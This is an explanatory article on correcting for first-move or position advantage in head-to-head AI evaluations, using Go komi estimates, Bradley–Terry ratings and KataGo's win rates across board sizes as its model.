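# Correcting for Seat Advantage in Head-to-Head AI Evaluation with a Komi-Like Offset

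## Seats, first-move advantage and ratings from paired games

Head-to-head evaluation matches AI systems in pairs, in a game, a negotiation or a contest for a judge's preference, and turns the wins and losses into ratings. The two sides rarely start level, because one moves first, speaks first or plays the role that the rules favour, and some of its wins are due to that position. Go players have corrected for this since the 1920s by giving the second player extra points, called komi. A komi-like correction for AI evaluation would estimate one number from many matches and use it to remove the position's effect from every result.

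Suppose model A plays 100 games against model B, moves first in 80 of them, and wins 60. A's lead could come entirely from moving first more often, so the total alone doesn't show how much of it is due to skill. If the two models are equally good and the first mover wins two-thirds of games, A should expect to win about 53 of the 80 games it opened and 7 of the other 20, for a total of 60.

Lopsided schedules occur in real data. MT-Bench is a set of conversation tasks on which a judge, often a language model, compares two chatbots' answers. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) found that claude-v1's answers appeared second far more often than first in the MT-Bench comparisons, while llama-13b's mostly appeared first. They estimate that the second position carried a small advantage, but the uncertainty interval includes zero, so it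 is unclear how much the skewed schedule distorted the ranking.

### What a seat is

A seat is a contestant's position in a match, such as moving first, speaking first, playing a given role or being shown first to a judge. In chess the seats are White, who moves first, and Black. White scores about 55% in large databases of human games, counting a draw as half a win. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform run by Kaggle on which language models play each other. To cancel White's advantage, each model plays 20 chess games as White and 20 as Black against each opponent.

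A negotiation can have two kinds of seat at once, buyer or seller and first or second to name a price. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the two independently in a test where a model haggles over a single price with a simulated counterpart. Who opens seems to matter, since *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a lower average deal price when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did.

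Seats are more unequal in hidden-role games. In the version of Werewolf that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues use, two of eight players are secretly werewolves who kill a player each night. The other six, the village side, try to identify the werewolves and vote them out by day. One of the six, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player. When Gemini 3 Pro Preview played all eight parts in 500 games under the standard rules, the village side won 73.4%.

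When a judge compares two answers, the seat is the slot where an answer appears on the page. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed twelve AI judges the same pairs of answers in both orders. On average, the judges picked the first slot both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot both times in 4.2%. A judge that picks the same slot both times has preferred each answer once, so those verdicts give no information about which answer is better.

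The Werewolf figure comes from self-play, in which copies of one system fill every seat. Self-play isolates the seat advantage because the players don't differ in skill. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) reports that the opening player won most often over 10,000 games of UNO, even though every agent chose its cards at random.

### What komi does

In Go, Black moves first. At the end, both sides count their points, and White then adds the komi, which is 6.5 points under Japanese and Korean rules and 7.5 under Chinese rules. If Black finishes 5 points ahead on the board under a 6.5-point komi, White wins by 1.5. The half point prevents ties. A komi is fair for a given population of players and set of rules if Black and White win equally often. The Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go organisation, raised komi from 5.5 to 6.5 points in 2002, citing a 51.86%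 win rate for Black under the old komi.

Komi works in Go because the game ends in a score. Chess, Werewolf and judges' verdicts produce only a winner or sometimes a draw, so there is no score to add 6.5 points to. A komi for these contests has to be an offset on a scale of playing strength, which must be built first.

### From win rates to ratings

A model's win rate is the number of games it won divided by the number it played, usually with a draw counted as half a win. It is easy to understand but depends heavily on the opponents. It is also an awkward scale for seat advantage because it can't exceed 100%. A seat that raises one player's win rate from 50% to 60% can't add the same 10 percentage points for a player who already wins 95% of the time.

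Log-odds avoid this problem. If p is the probability of winning, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An even match has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A 60% chance has odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405, and a 40% chance has log-odds of −0.405. The seat that raised the even player's chance to 60% therefore adds 0.405 to the log-odds. Adding the same 0.405 to the 95% player's log-odds raises that player's chance to 96.6%. Whatever amount is added, the resulting probability always stays between 0 and 1.

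The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns log-odds into ratings. As Butler and Whelan (2000) set it out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, each contestant has a positive "worth", and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their worths. Take logarithms, call the logarithm of A's worth its strength s(A), and the ratio becomes a difference:

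log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B)

A computer then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,038 votes from users comparing data analyses by 12 language models. It added a small penalty to keep models with few votes from getting extreme strengths. Only differences between strengths affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. *DSArena* makes the strengths sum to zero, while Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give the weakest chess model a rating of 0.

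The model assumes that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1, even if A and C have never met. This assumption fails when three players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Elo ratings, named after the chess organiser Arpad Elo, express the same differences in smaller units. By convention, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.303, one unit of log-odds equals 400/2.303, or about 174 Elo points. Elo's original method updates the ratings after each game, but the "Elo" on an AI leaderboard is often a Bradley–Terry fit to all the results at once, converted to the Elo scale. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues produce their chess ratings this way.

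According to the 2002 Go figure, Black won 51.86% of games, so Black's odds of winning were 0.5186/0.4814, or 1.077. The natural logarithm of 1.077 is 0.074, and multiplying that by 174 gives about 13 Elo points, which is the advantage Black still had after White received 5.5 points. The table converts this and some other win rates in the same way.

| Win rate | Where it comes from | Odds | Log-odds | Elo points |
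|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.86% | Black in Go with a komi of 5.5 | 1.08 | 0.074 | 13 |
| 55% | White in human chess | 1.22 | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | Model A in the opening example | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 73.4% | The village side in Werewolf self-play | 2.76 | 1.02 | 176 |
| 90.9% | A 400-point Elo lead | 10 | 2.30 | 400 |

Seat advantages of this size can matter on a leaderboard. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rate Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 in chess and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at 1297. If White's edge among language models is anything like its edge among humans, always having White would be worth more than the 28 points between them. (The uncertainty on each rating is about 100 points either way, so the order of those two is unsettled regardless.)

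### One offset for every pair

A seat offset is a number added to the strength difference to account for the seat. Call it k, in log-odds:

log-odds that A beats B when A has the first seat = s(A) − s(B) + k

log-odds that A beats B when B has the first seat = s(A) − s(B) − k

Butler and Whelan, who write about sports teams playing at home or away, credit this extension to a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver and note that the advantage is "assumed to be the same for all teams". For AI models, this means the first seat is worth the same k whether the strongest model opens against the weakest or the weakest against the strongest, and even for two models that have never met.

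Knowing k resolves the opening puzzle, because the same match record implies different strengths for A depending on k. If the first mover wins 55% of games between equals, A is the better model by about 50 Elo points and would win about 57% of games with the seats shared evenly. If the first mover wins two games in three, A and B are equally strong. If the first mover wins 75%, A is the weaker model by about 45 points, and its 60% is slightly less than an equally strong model would be expected to score with 80 first moves.

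A single k can work for all models if they have the same seat gap, which is a model's strength in the first seat minus its strength in the second. Such models are exchangeable, meaning that one could replace another without changing the expected size of the seat effect. (Statisticians also use the word for a broader property of random variables.) Butler and Whelan don't use the word, but they state the same condition for a single order effect, that the difference between home and away strength must be the same for every team.

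Exchangeable models can differ in strength by any amount. Suppose P has an average strength of 0 over the two seats, Q has an average of 1, and both have a seat gap of 0.2. Q wins about 73% of their games, but the two are exchangeable, and one offset of 0.2 describes both. A third model, R, has the same average strength as P but a seat gap of −0.2 because it plays better when it can respond, so P and R are equally strong but not exchangeable.

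When two models play each other, the seat effect in their match is the average of their two seat gaps. That average is 0.2 for P and Q, but zero for P and R. When P moves first against R, both models are in their stronger seats, and when R moves first, both are in their weaker seats, so the games come out even either way. Someone who looked only at these games would conclude that seats don't matter, though the seat affects how well each model plays.

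Real models have differed in how much they gain or lose by moving first. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, ran twelve models through three strategy games in both move orders. For most of them, the win rate moving first was within about five percentage points of the win rate moving second. Gemini-2-Flash did 13.2 points better moving first, while Qwen-Max did 16.7 points worse and ChatGPT-4o 21.7 points worse. The study has roughly 360 rounds per model, and if the rounds were independent, chance alone would often produce a difference of five points but seldom one of 17 or 22. The models are old and the games are simple, so the exact figures shouldn't carry over to current systems. Still, any single offset fitted to that pool would apply the same correction for moving first to Gemini-2-Flash, which appears to benefit from it, and to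 ChatGPT-4o, which appears to be hurt by it.

### Which strength to measure

Removing the seat effect requires deciding what to measure, and people who build benchmarks may want any of three quantities. The first is a model's average strength over both seats, which an equal split of colours in chess is meant to measure. The second is its strength in one seat. For example, a company that wants an agent to buy supplies has little use for knowing how well it sells. The third is its strength in the mix of seats it will meet in use, which could be 80% one seat and 20% the other.

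A model that wins more games on an even average of the two seats can still win fewer in a job that uses one seat more often. In an invented example, model X wins 70% of games from the first seat and 40% from the second, while model Y, against the same opponent, wins 56% from either. Y is ahead on the even average, 56% to 55%. But in a job that puts the model in the first seat four times out of five, X is ahead, 64% to 56%.

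Weighting the roles needs even more care when a game has more than two seats. A player dealt a random role in the eight-player Werewolf game is an ordinary villager half the time, a werewolf a quarter of the time, and the Seer or the Doctor an eighth of the time each. Averaging the four roles equally would double the weight of the Seer and the Doctor. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues instead estimate each model's win rate in each role, then give more weight to the roles that best separate the models. Their breakdown by role reveals weaknesses that can't be seen in one overall number. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning both did worse as the Seer. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which describes a competition built on four games including the similar Secret Mafia, offers a role-balanced schedule for testing new agents.

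If the models are exchangeable, their seat gaps are equal, so changing seats shifts every model's strength by the same amount. The ranking is then the same for the first seat, the second seat and any mix of the two, and a leaderboard doesn't need to state which it uses. When seat gaps differ, as they do for X and Y, the ranking can depend on that choice, so evaluators have to decide which strength to measure before an offset can correct the ranking.

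## How komi is estimated from records of Go games

Estimating a fair komi takes a large collection of finished games, which should all have the same known komi and no handicap stones. If Black's win rate is above 50%, komi is too low, and the next step is to find how many results one more point would change.

Those results are easy to spot in the records. If Black won a game by half a point, one more point of komi would have given it to White by half a point. If Black won by more than that, the game would still have been Black's. So the share of games that Black won by half a point is the amount that one extra point takes off Black's win rate. Dividing Black's surplus over 50% by that share gives the number of points to add:

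fair komi = current komi + (Black's win rate − 50%) ÷ (share of games that one point turns)

If Black wins 53% of games at a komi of 5.5, and each additional point of komi turns 2% of games from Black wins into White wins, the fair komi is 5.5 + 3/2, or 7. This is the same as finding the median of Black's lead on the board before komi, because Black wins half the games at that komi. The exact margin matters only in close games. Black keeps a 30-point win under any komi that a tournament would consider, so the estimate would be the same if the margin were 40 points.

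### Clegg's calculation

Roger Clegg worked through this in "The Value of the First Move", a 1977 article in the *American Go Journal*. Joel Olson later copied the full text into an online discussion begun by van Rongen (2002), *Komi Statistics*.

Clegg had 2,404 games by Japanese professionals. About 2,000 of them were all the professional games of 1961 and 1962 except televised games and games without komi. The other 358 were final games of tournaments in the 1975 and 1976 editions of the Kido Yearbook, a Japanese annual. Some games used a komi of 4.5, so Clegg converted them to 5.5 by taking a point from Black, which turned Black's half-point wins into half-point losses.

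After the conversion, Black had 1,314 wins and White 1,090, a win rate of 54.66% for Black. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of p(1−p)/n for a win rate p in n games, which is 1.0 percentage points here. Clegg gives the 95% range, about two standard errors each way, as 52.6% to 56.7%. The whole range is above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for Black's lead.

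He then counted the close games at each margin, after a komi of 5.5:

| Winning margin | Games White won | Games Black won |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 | 74 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 80 | 67 |
| 3.5 | 56 | 68 |
| 4.5 | 53 | 42 |
| 5.5 | 31 | 28 |

Because the counts are noisy, Clegg estimated the peak of the distribution instead of relying on the 74 half-point wins alone. He judged that it was between 70 and 80 games and used 75. That is 3.1% of the 2,404 games, so one point of komi should lower Black's win rate by 3.1 percentage points. Black's surplus was 4.66 percentage points, so removing it would take 4.66/3.1 = 1.5 more points of komi, which makes the fair komi 7.0. A peak of 80 games would make it 6.9, and a peak of 70 would make it 7.1.

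Clegg's estimate of komi ranges from 6.3 to 7.8, mostly because of uncertainty in Black's win rate. The upper end corresponds to a win rate of 56.7% combined with a peak of only 70 games.

The table also allows a check that doesn't require guessing the peak. Suppose komi had been 7, so that a Black lead of 7 on the board was a tie. White would have won the 74 games that Black won by half a point, and the 67 that Black won by 1.5 points would have been ties. Black would then have 1,173 wins and White 1,164, which is about as even as 2,404 games could be expected to get.

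Clegg also uses evidence from handicap games, in which Black starts with extra stones on the board and White moves first. If moving first is worth 7 points, an extra stone is worth 14, because it turns a 7-point deficit into a 7-point lead. A two-stone handicap should then be worth 21 points and a three-stone handicap 35. Clegg writes that these values fit the results of professional handicap games well, but he doesn't give the results.

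He concluded that "a further change to 6 1/2 is obviously required", and that Black leads by 7 when both sides play perfectly. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the calculation finds the komi at which a particular group of professionals, mistakes included, would have won equally often with either colour. It doesn't show that their mistakes cancel out. In *Komi in the AI age*, a forum thread begun by golem7, Dave Sigaty calls the leap from such statistics to a perfect komi unwarranted.

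### Resignations and selected games

Clegg's table covers only 716 games, under a third of his sample. A player who is far behind usually resigns, and the record then shows a winner but no margin. Resigned games still count towards the win rate, and they don't distort the rest of the calculation provided they were all lopsided.

Games that end in resignation have no final margin, so they are missing from the data used to estimate komi. Clegg's sample has 157 games with a margin of half a point and only 59 with a margin of 5.5, and he attributes the steep drop to resignations. Estimating komi from the peak of the margin distribution instead of an average over all margins reduces the resulting error, since a player who is half a point behind has good reason to play on. But the peak still leaves out any half-point games that ended in resignation.

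A sample with too many resignations makes the estimate of fair komi too high. It has too few close games, so a point of komi seems to change fewer results than it really does. If Clegg had found the same win rate but half as many games at each margin, his method would have given a fair komi of 8.5. He refused to use games selected by editors for this reason, writing that editors like exciting games and that those tend to end in resignation.

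Online collections can be much worse than Clegg's sample in this respect. In the forum thread *Komi power* (2013), one player reports that over 300 of the first 400 games on gokifu.com ended in resignation and only about 80 reached scoring. Of those 80, 15 had margins above 7 points, and the remaining 65 or so were spread over 14 possible results, from a White win by 6.5 to a Black win by 6.5. Each result therefore accounts for about 1.2% of all the games on average, compared with 2.5% in Clegg's table.

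### The recount and the Japanese survey

Jan van Rongen repeated the exercise in January 2002 with GoGoD, a database of professional games. He used over 7,000 games played at a komi of 5.5, mostly from top tournaments and matches in Japan and Korea. Black won 53.6% of them, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, and 2.9% were half-point wins for Black. A komi of 6.5 would have given those half-point wins to White, leaving Black with 50.7%. The fair komi based on these numbers is about 6.7, a little below Clegg's 7.0 and well within his range.

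In the recount, Black's win rate was steady from 1941 to 1999, staying between 51.9% and 54.0% in each period. Black won between 2.4% and 3.1% of games in each period by half a point. In 2000–2001, however, Black won 57.1% of games. Van Rongen warned that the 450 games from those two years might be too few for a reliable estimate, and with a standard error of 2.3 points, the increase could well be chance.

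A smaller set of 688 games under Chinese rules provides a check on the value of a point. Chinese scoring counts each side's stones as well as its territory. The two totals normally add up to 361, the number of intersections on the board, so Black's lead is almost always odd. Raising komi from 5.5 to 6.5 changes hardly any results, because almost no game ends with Black ahead by 6. Raising it to 7.5 also gives White every game in which Black led by 7.

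Those games made up 6.4% of the Chinese set, or 3.2% for each of the two points, which agrees well with the Japanese and Korean figures. Van Rongen's table lists this as the effect of raising komi to 3.25 stones (6.5 points), but changing the result of those games takes 3.75 stones (7.5 points). Black won 54.3% of the games in the set and would have won 47.9% with a komi of 7.5, so neither available komi was exactly fair, but 7.5 was closer. China moved to 7.5 in spring 2002.

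Japan used a bigger sample to make its decision. According to Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2002* (2002), the main factor was a survey of about 15,000 tournament games from 1996 to 2001, in which Black won 51.86%. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so Black's win rate was more than four standard errors above 50%. The directors voted for a komi of 6.5 in September 2002, nearly half a century after the Oza became the first tournament to use 5.5.

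The survey was strong evidence that a komi of 5.5 was too low, but weaker evidence for 6.5. If a point of komi is worth 3.1 percentage points of win rate, Black's surplus of 1.86 percentage points was worth only 0.6 of a point, and the fair komi was 6.1. Raising komi to 6.5 should have lowered Black's win rate to about 49%, leaving White slightly ahead. The change still made sense, because 49% is closer to even than 51.86%.

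### What happened at 6.5

In the first seven months of 2005, White won 49.48% of 1,042 games, and Nihon Ki-in's *History of Topics 2005* (2005) took this as a sign that the reform "has achieved its goal". But these games alone were too few to show whether the extra point had any effect. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the result fits a true win rate for Black of anything from 47.5% to 53.6%, a range that includes Black's old win rate of 51.86%.

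A much larger count comes from Mamumamu, the pen name of a Japanese analyst. Dave Sigaty translated the results for *The size of komi*, a forum thread begun by sorin. From 2003 to 2017, Black won 29,660 of 58,559 domestic games, or 50.65%. The standard error is 0.2 percentage points, so Black probably kept a small advantage. Black's yearly win rate ranged from 49.33% in 2005 to 52.00% in 2008, but with roughly 4,000 games a year, chance alone produces swings of that size.

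The next table compares the main samples. The last column applies Clegg's 3.1 percentage points per point of komi to all of them.

| Sample | Komi | Games | Black's win rate | Standard error | Implied fair komi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg, 1961–62 and 1975–76 yearbooks | 5.5 | 2,404 | 54.66% | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| van Rongen, 1941–2001 | 5.5 | over 7,000 | 53.6% | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Nihon Ki-in, 1996–2001 | 5.5 | about 15,000 | 51.86% | 0.4 | 6.1 |
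| Nihon Ki-in, January–July 2005 | 6.5 | 1,042 | 50.52% | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Mamumamu, in sorin's thread, 2003–2017 | 6.5 | 58,559 | 50.65% | 0.2 | 6.7 |

If the method were exact and the samples comparable, the values in the last column would differ only by chance. The clearest conflict is between the two largest samples. Black's win rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from the Nihon Ki-in survey to Mamumamu's count, with a standard error of about 0.5, but the recount implies that a point of komi should have lowered it by 2.9 percentage points.

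The forecast based on van Rongen's 53.6% was 50.7% for Black at a komi of 6.5, and Black then won 50.65%. The match is probably luck, because van Rongen's games came mainly from top events in two countries and went back to 1941, while Mamumamu counted all domestic games in Japan. The Nihon Ki-in survey is a better baseline for Mamumamu's count because it covers Japanese professionals in the years just before the change.

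Even so, the before and after samples differ, with the survey averaging about 2,500 games a year and Mamumamu's count about 3,900. Official and unofficial figures also sometimes disagree. The Nihon Ki-in lists 2016 among the years when White won more often, but Mamumamu has Black winning 51.10% of games that year. Sigaty suggests that the official number may include international games.

The official figure for Black's win rate at 5.5 komi isn't settled either. In *Current statistics?* (2006), a discussion on the Go wiki Sensei's Library, the Go historian John Fairbairn gives the rate in the last survey at that komi as 52.42%, which makes the fall 1.8 percentage points. Depending on which figure is right, the extra point of komi had between 40% and 60% of the effect that the recount implies.

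More recent results have stayed close to even. The Nihon Ki-in reported that Black won 49.52% of 4,208 games in 2018, and asked whether komi should go back to 5.5. The standard error is 0.8 points, so one such year doesn't justify changing komi. *2020 statscast for Japan* (Fairbairn, 2021) reports that Black won 1,773 official games in 2020 and White won 1,754. Without the preliminary rounds, White led 419 to 384, but this is weak evidence of an edge among the top players because it is only about 1.2 standard errors from an even split.

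Japan has kept a komi of 6.5, which appears in the Nihon Ki-in's rules for a qualifying round of its professional entrance exam, *2027 年度 冬季棋士採用試験(東京本院) 合同予選実施要項*. Korea also uses 6.5, and Cho and Jang (2019), in *Analysis of Korean Baduk rating system and dum*, report that many professionals there still preferred Black and won more often with it. (Baduk and dum are the Korean words for Go and komi.) They therefore added an effect for playing Black to a Bradley–Terry model, so that the ratings account for any advantage that remains after komi. For China, an unofficial count in the forum thread *Komi and winrate statistics* (2025) shows that Black's yearly win rate with a komi of 7.5 fell to 49.1% in 2021 and rose to 53.4% in 2024.

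### Do players adapt to komi?

The recount assumes that players would have made the same moves under a different komi. In a reply to van Rongen's post, Robert Jasiek called this assumption "very unrealistic".

If Black leads by 6 points on the board near the end of a game, Black is winning at a komi of 5.5 and has no reason to take risks. At 6.5, Black is losing by half a point and will try hard to gain one more. The recount gives all such games to White, but Black would have won some of them. White has a similar incentive when Black leads by 7. At 5.5, White is losing by 1.5 points and might not bother to reduce the loss, but at 6.5 a single point would win the game. These two effects bias the recount in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the records which is stronger.

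Jasiek thought komi also changes how players open the game. He guessed that at least half of professionals adjust their style to it, and pointed out that almost nobody still plays as if there were no komi. Bill Spight, who reviewed Clegg's article before publication, had made a similar point in a note printed with it, warning that a change in White's attitude "might change everything". He wrote that before komi, Black could play solidly and expect to win by about three points, so White had to seek complications, whereas with a komi of 4.5, White could wait and Black had to be enterprising.

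Van Rongen answered with a game from June 2001. Seo Pong-su, playing Black in a Korean tournament, checked the komi with the scorer mid-game and was told it was 6.5, when it was actually 5.5. The game ended with Seo 6 points ahead on the board, so the officials first recorded a half-point loss and later reversed it. Seo had believed that he needed a seventh point and hadn't found it. This is close to the experiment one would want to run, but it is only one game.

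Spight's own data are better evidence against adaptation. He separated the games played at 4.5 komi from those played at 5.5, expecting to see a difference, but Black's median lead on the board was 7 points in both groups. If players had fully adapted, that lead would have risen by a point along with komi. In golem7's thread, Spight recalled that each group had about 1,400 games and said that both groups pointed to a komi of 6.5.

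Samples of that size can't settle the matter, though. With 1,400 games, the median is uncertain by about 0.8 points each way, and the difference between two such medians by about 1.2, so Spight could have missed a shift of a whole point. The Japanese figures from before and after the 2002 change imply a smaller shift in fair komi, from 6.1 to 6.7. Black may have partly adapted, which would explain that shift and be consistent with what Spight saw, but a difference between the samples would explain the shift just as well.

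Players may also have needed time to adjust, in which case results from the first years at 6.5 komi would be misleading. Black won 50.2% of Mamumamu's games from 2003 to 2005 and 50.8% from 2006 to 2017. We would expect a rise if Black slowly learned to cope with the higher komi, but the difference is about one standard error, so there may have been no change.

Having the same players use both komi values in the same season would best separate adaptation from differences between samples. Professional Go came closest to this around 2000, when some Korean tournaments had moved to 6.5 and others still used 5.5. In Van Rongen's data, Black won 51.7% of 590 games at 6.5, nearly all of them Korean and from after 1998, and 57.1% of 450 games at 5.5 from 2000 and 2001, some of them Japanese. The difference of 5.4 percentage points has a standard error of 3.1, so it is compatible with the full effect,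 half the effect or none.

In *Is Komi standard play?*, jug quotes a player called Dusk Eagle, who argues that the only valid way to learn the win rate at another komi is to collect many games played at it. That may be too strict for choosing a first value. The half-point count correctly showed which way Japan should move komi, and a one-point change brought Black closer to even. The count was less reliable for estimating the size of the effect, which matters when deciding whether to change komi again. If another point of komi lowered Black's win rate by 2.9 percentage points, a komi of 7.5 would take Black from 50.65% to 47.8% and make the game less fair. If it lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points, as seen after 2002, Black would win about 49.4% of games, roughly as close to even as now.

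### Why Go suits the method

Measuring Black's win rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 games, which is how many Japanese professionals play in two and a half years. Each pair of language models on Kaggle's platform plays only 40 chess games, and a win rate estimated from those has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a seat advantage has to be estimated from many pairs together.

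Even a busy professional doesn't play enough games for a personal estimate. In 2018, Iyama Yuta, one of Japan's leading players, won 13 of 29 games with Black (45%) and 22 of 32 with White (69%). That difference is only about two standard errors from zero.

Go also assigns colours largely without regard to who is stronger. In the Nihon Ki-in's qualifying round, the organisers fix the pairings and colours for each numbered place in the schedule, then draw lots to assign players to places. In title matches, the players draw for colours in the first game and then alternate, so one of them can have Black in four games out of seven. One participant in van Rongen's discussion worried that the weaker player might get White more often. That can happen in a single match, but over thousands of games the draw gives White to the stronger player about as often as to the weaker one. The lopsided MT-Bench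 comparisons have no similar draw to balance strength between the seats.

If colors are drawn fairly, the opponents don't have to be equally strong. A mismatch raises Black's lead in some games and lowers it in others, so the median stays roughly the same. But the estimate is less precise, because lopsided games end far from the median and provide little information about where it is. Professionals are close enough in strength that one point of komi changes the result of about 3% of their games.

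The last advantage of Go records is that they include the margin of each game, so one set of games at a single komi is enough to estimate both Black's advantage and the value of a point. Near an even win rate, Clegg's 3.1 percentage points per point of komi correspond to 0.12 in log-odds, or about 22 Elo points. Margins are an imperfect basis for these estimates even in Go, because players try to win rather than to win by as much as possible. Contests without a score have no half-point wins to count, so their offset has to be estimated from wins and losses alone.

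## How fair komi changes with the players, board and time limit

The samples of professional games, all played by people on a 19×19 board, give a fair komi of between 6.1 and 7.0 points. Go programs can play themselves on any board and at any komi, so their games can show how much fair komi depends on the players and the conditions.

### Perfect komi and fair komi

Perfect komi is the komi at which a game without mistakes ends in a tie. It depends only on the rules and the board size. Fair komi, at which Black and White win equally often, also depends on the players and the mistakes they make.

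Programs have probably found the perfect komi for very small boards. The KataGo project, which develops a Go program, publishes opening books for these boards. On 7×7, the books use a komi of 8 under Japanese rules and 9 under Chinese-style rules. The developers say this isn't a proof, but the main lines of play hardly changed as the 7×7 books grew fiftyfold. On 9×9, the values are 6 and 7, but the analysis is much less certain.

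Nobody knows the perfect komi for 19×19. It can't be 6.5 or 7.5, because a half point rules out ties, so one side would win every flawless game. That advantage matters more as mistakes become rarer, but in *AI komi*, a forum thread begun by Fairbairn, one player argues that it hardly matters to weak players, whose mistakes lose them far more than half a point.

Perfect and fair komi can differ even for a very strong program. *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size* (2020), by KataGo's developer, lightvector, gives the program's estimated win rates for every square board from 7×7 to 19×19. On 11×11 under Chinese rules, lightvector thinks the perfect komi is either 5 or 7, and more likely 7. But KataGo's estimated win rate for Black is 39% at a komi of 7 and 59% at any komi from 5.5 to 6.5. Black can probably tie at 7 but has a much harder game than White, so a komi of about 6 is slightly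 fairer in practice.

### A curve with a location and a slope

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, built a program that predicts its chance of winning at every komi at once. They assumed that the chance follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, which has two parameters, α and β. For Black on an empty board, it is

chance that Black wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − komi)))

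In log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds that Black wins = β × (α − komi)

The location, α, is Black's expected lead on the board before komi. Black's chance of winning is 50% when komi equals α, so α is the fair komi for the program playing itself. The slope, β, is how much one point changes the log-odds of winning. Between equal players, the seat offset in Go is therefore β × (α − komi).

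Suppose α is 7 and komi is 5.5, so Black has a 1.5-point advantage. If β is 0.12, Black wins 54.5% of games, about as often as in Clegg's sample of Japanese professionals. If β is 1, Black wins 82%.

Morandin and colleagues put the useful range of β between about 0.01 and 10. The low end describes a very weak player at the start of a 19×19 game, for whom a 50-point bonus would raise the chance of winning from 50% to only 62%. The high end describes a finished position, where one point turns a certain loss into a certain win.

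Wins and losses at one komi aren't enough to separate the two parameters. If Black wins 56% of games, the log-odds are 0.24, which could mean a lead of two points worth 0.12 each or a lead of half a point worth 0.48 per point. To separate them, Morandin and colleagues had SAI restart some of its training games from the middle with a different komi. If one side was ahead by 10 points, for example, they moved komi by 10 points in the other side's favour. The network therefore trained on results at many different komis, from positions where each komi made the game roughly even.

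*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used a method that resembles Clegg's and takes less computation. It took the final margin of each of 30 million self-play games and worked out who would have won at 41 komis. Like the recounts of professional games, this assumes that the players would have made the same moves at every komi. SAI's restarted games avoid the assumption because the program plays them at the new komi.

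In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained their program twice from scratch on 9×9 under Chinese-style scoring. Both times α settled at 7, although the final networks preferred different first moves. β kept rising slowly, so each point changed the win probability more as the program improved. The paper treats 7 as the komi for perfect play. α only measures where networks that still make mistakes break even, but KataGo's later opening books also give 7, which makes the paper's reading more plausible.

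### What a point is worth on different boards

KataGo's table shows how the slope changes with board size. The figures below are for Japanese rules. The fair komi in the last column comes from drawing a straight line between the two nearest win rates.

| Board | Black's win rate at 5.5 | Black's win rate at 6.5 | Change in log-odds | Change in Elo | Fair komi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 70% | 26% | 1.89 | 329 | 6.0 |
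| 11×11 | 59% | 37% | 0.90 | 156 | 5.9 |
| 13×13 | 59% | 45% | 0.56 | 98 | 6.1 |
| 15×15 | 60% | 48% | 0.49 | 84 | 6.3 |
| 17×17 | 57% | 48% | 0.36 | 63 | 6.3 |
| 19×19 | 56% | 49% | 0.28 | 49 | 6.3 |

Fair komi barely changes between 9×9 and 19×19, but a point is worth nearly seven times as much on the smaller board. lightvector attributes this difference in point value to game length, since a bigger board leaves more time for the lead to swing. The same number of points therefore produces a different log-odds offset on each board. A komi of 6.5 puts Black about 7 Elo points below an even game on 19×19 and about 180 below on 9×9.

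The effect of a point of komi also depends on the players. On 19×19, a point changes KataGo's win rate by 7 percentage points, or 0.28 in log-odds, compared with about 3 percentage points, or 0.12, in the counts of professional games.

In the same discussion, Dave Sigaty asked whether KataGo was weaker on small boards, since it had trained on roughly ten times as many 19×19 games as games of any other size. lightvector replied that weaker play would make the curve flatter, because a player who makes more mistakes benefits less from a small advantage. In the table, the curve instead gets steadily steeper as the board shrinks.

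These win rates are estimates, not counts of finished games. In Fairbairn's thread, lightvector says such a number reflects how often recent versions of the program would win under training conditions, averaged over the positions the search examines. KataGo's training games include deliberate randomness and use short searches, so lightvector expects a point to be worth even more in a serious match. The numbers also don't give a professional's chance of winning, because professionals play differently.

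A sigmoid with a location of 6.35 and a slope of 0.28 matches KataGo's 19×19 win rates to within half a percentage point at all five komi values from 5.5 to 7.5. A sigmoid doesn't fit the 8×8 estimates, where Black's win rate falls only from 95% at a komi of 4.5 to 84% at 8.5, then drops to 50% at 9 and 2% at 9.5. A sigmoid is symmetric around its location, so it can't fall slowly on one side and steeply on the other. lightvector attributes the 8×8 pattern to risky White tactics that probably don't work, but would lower the perfect komi by several points if they did.

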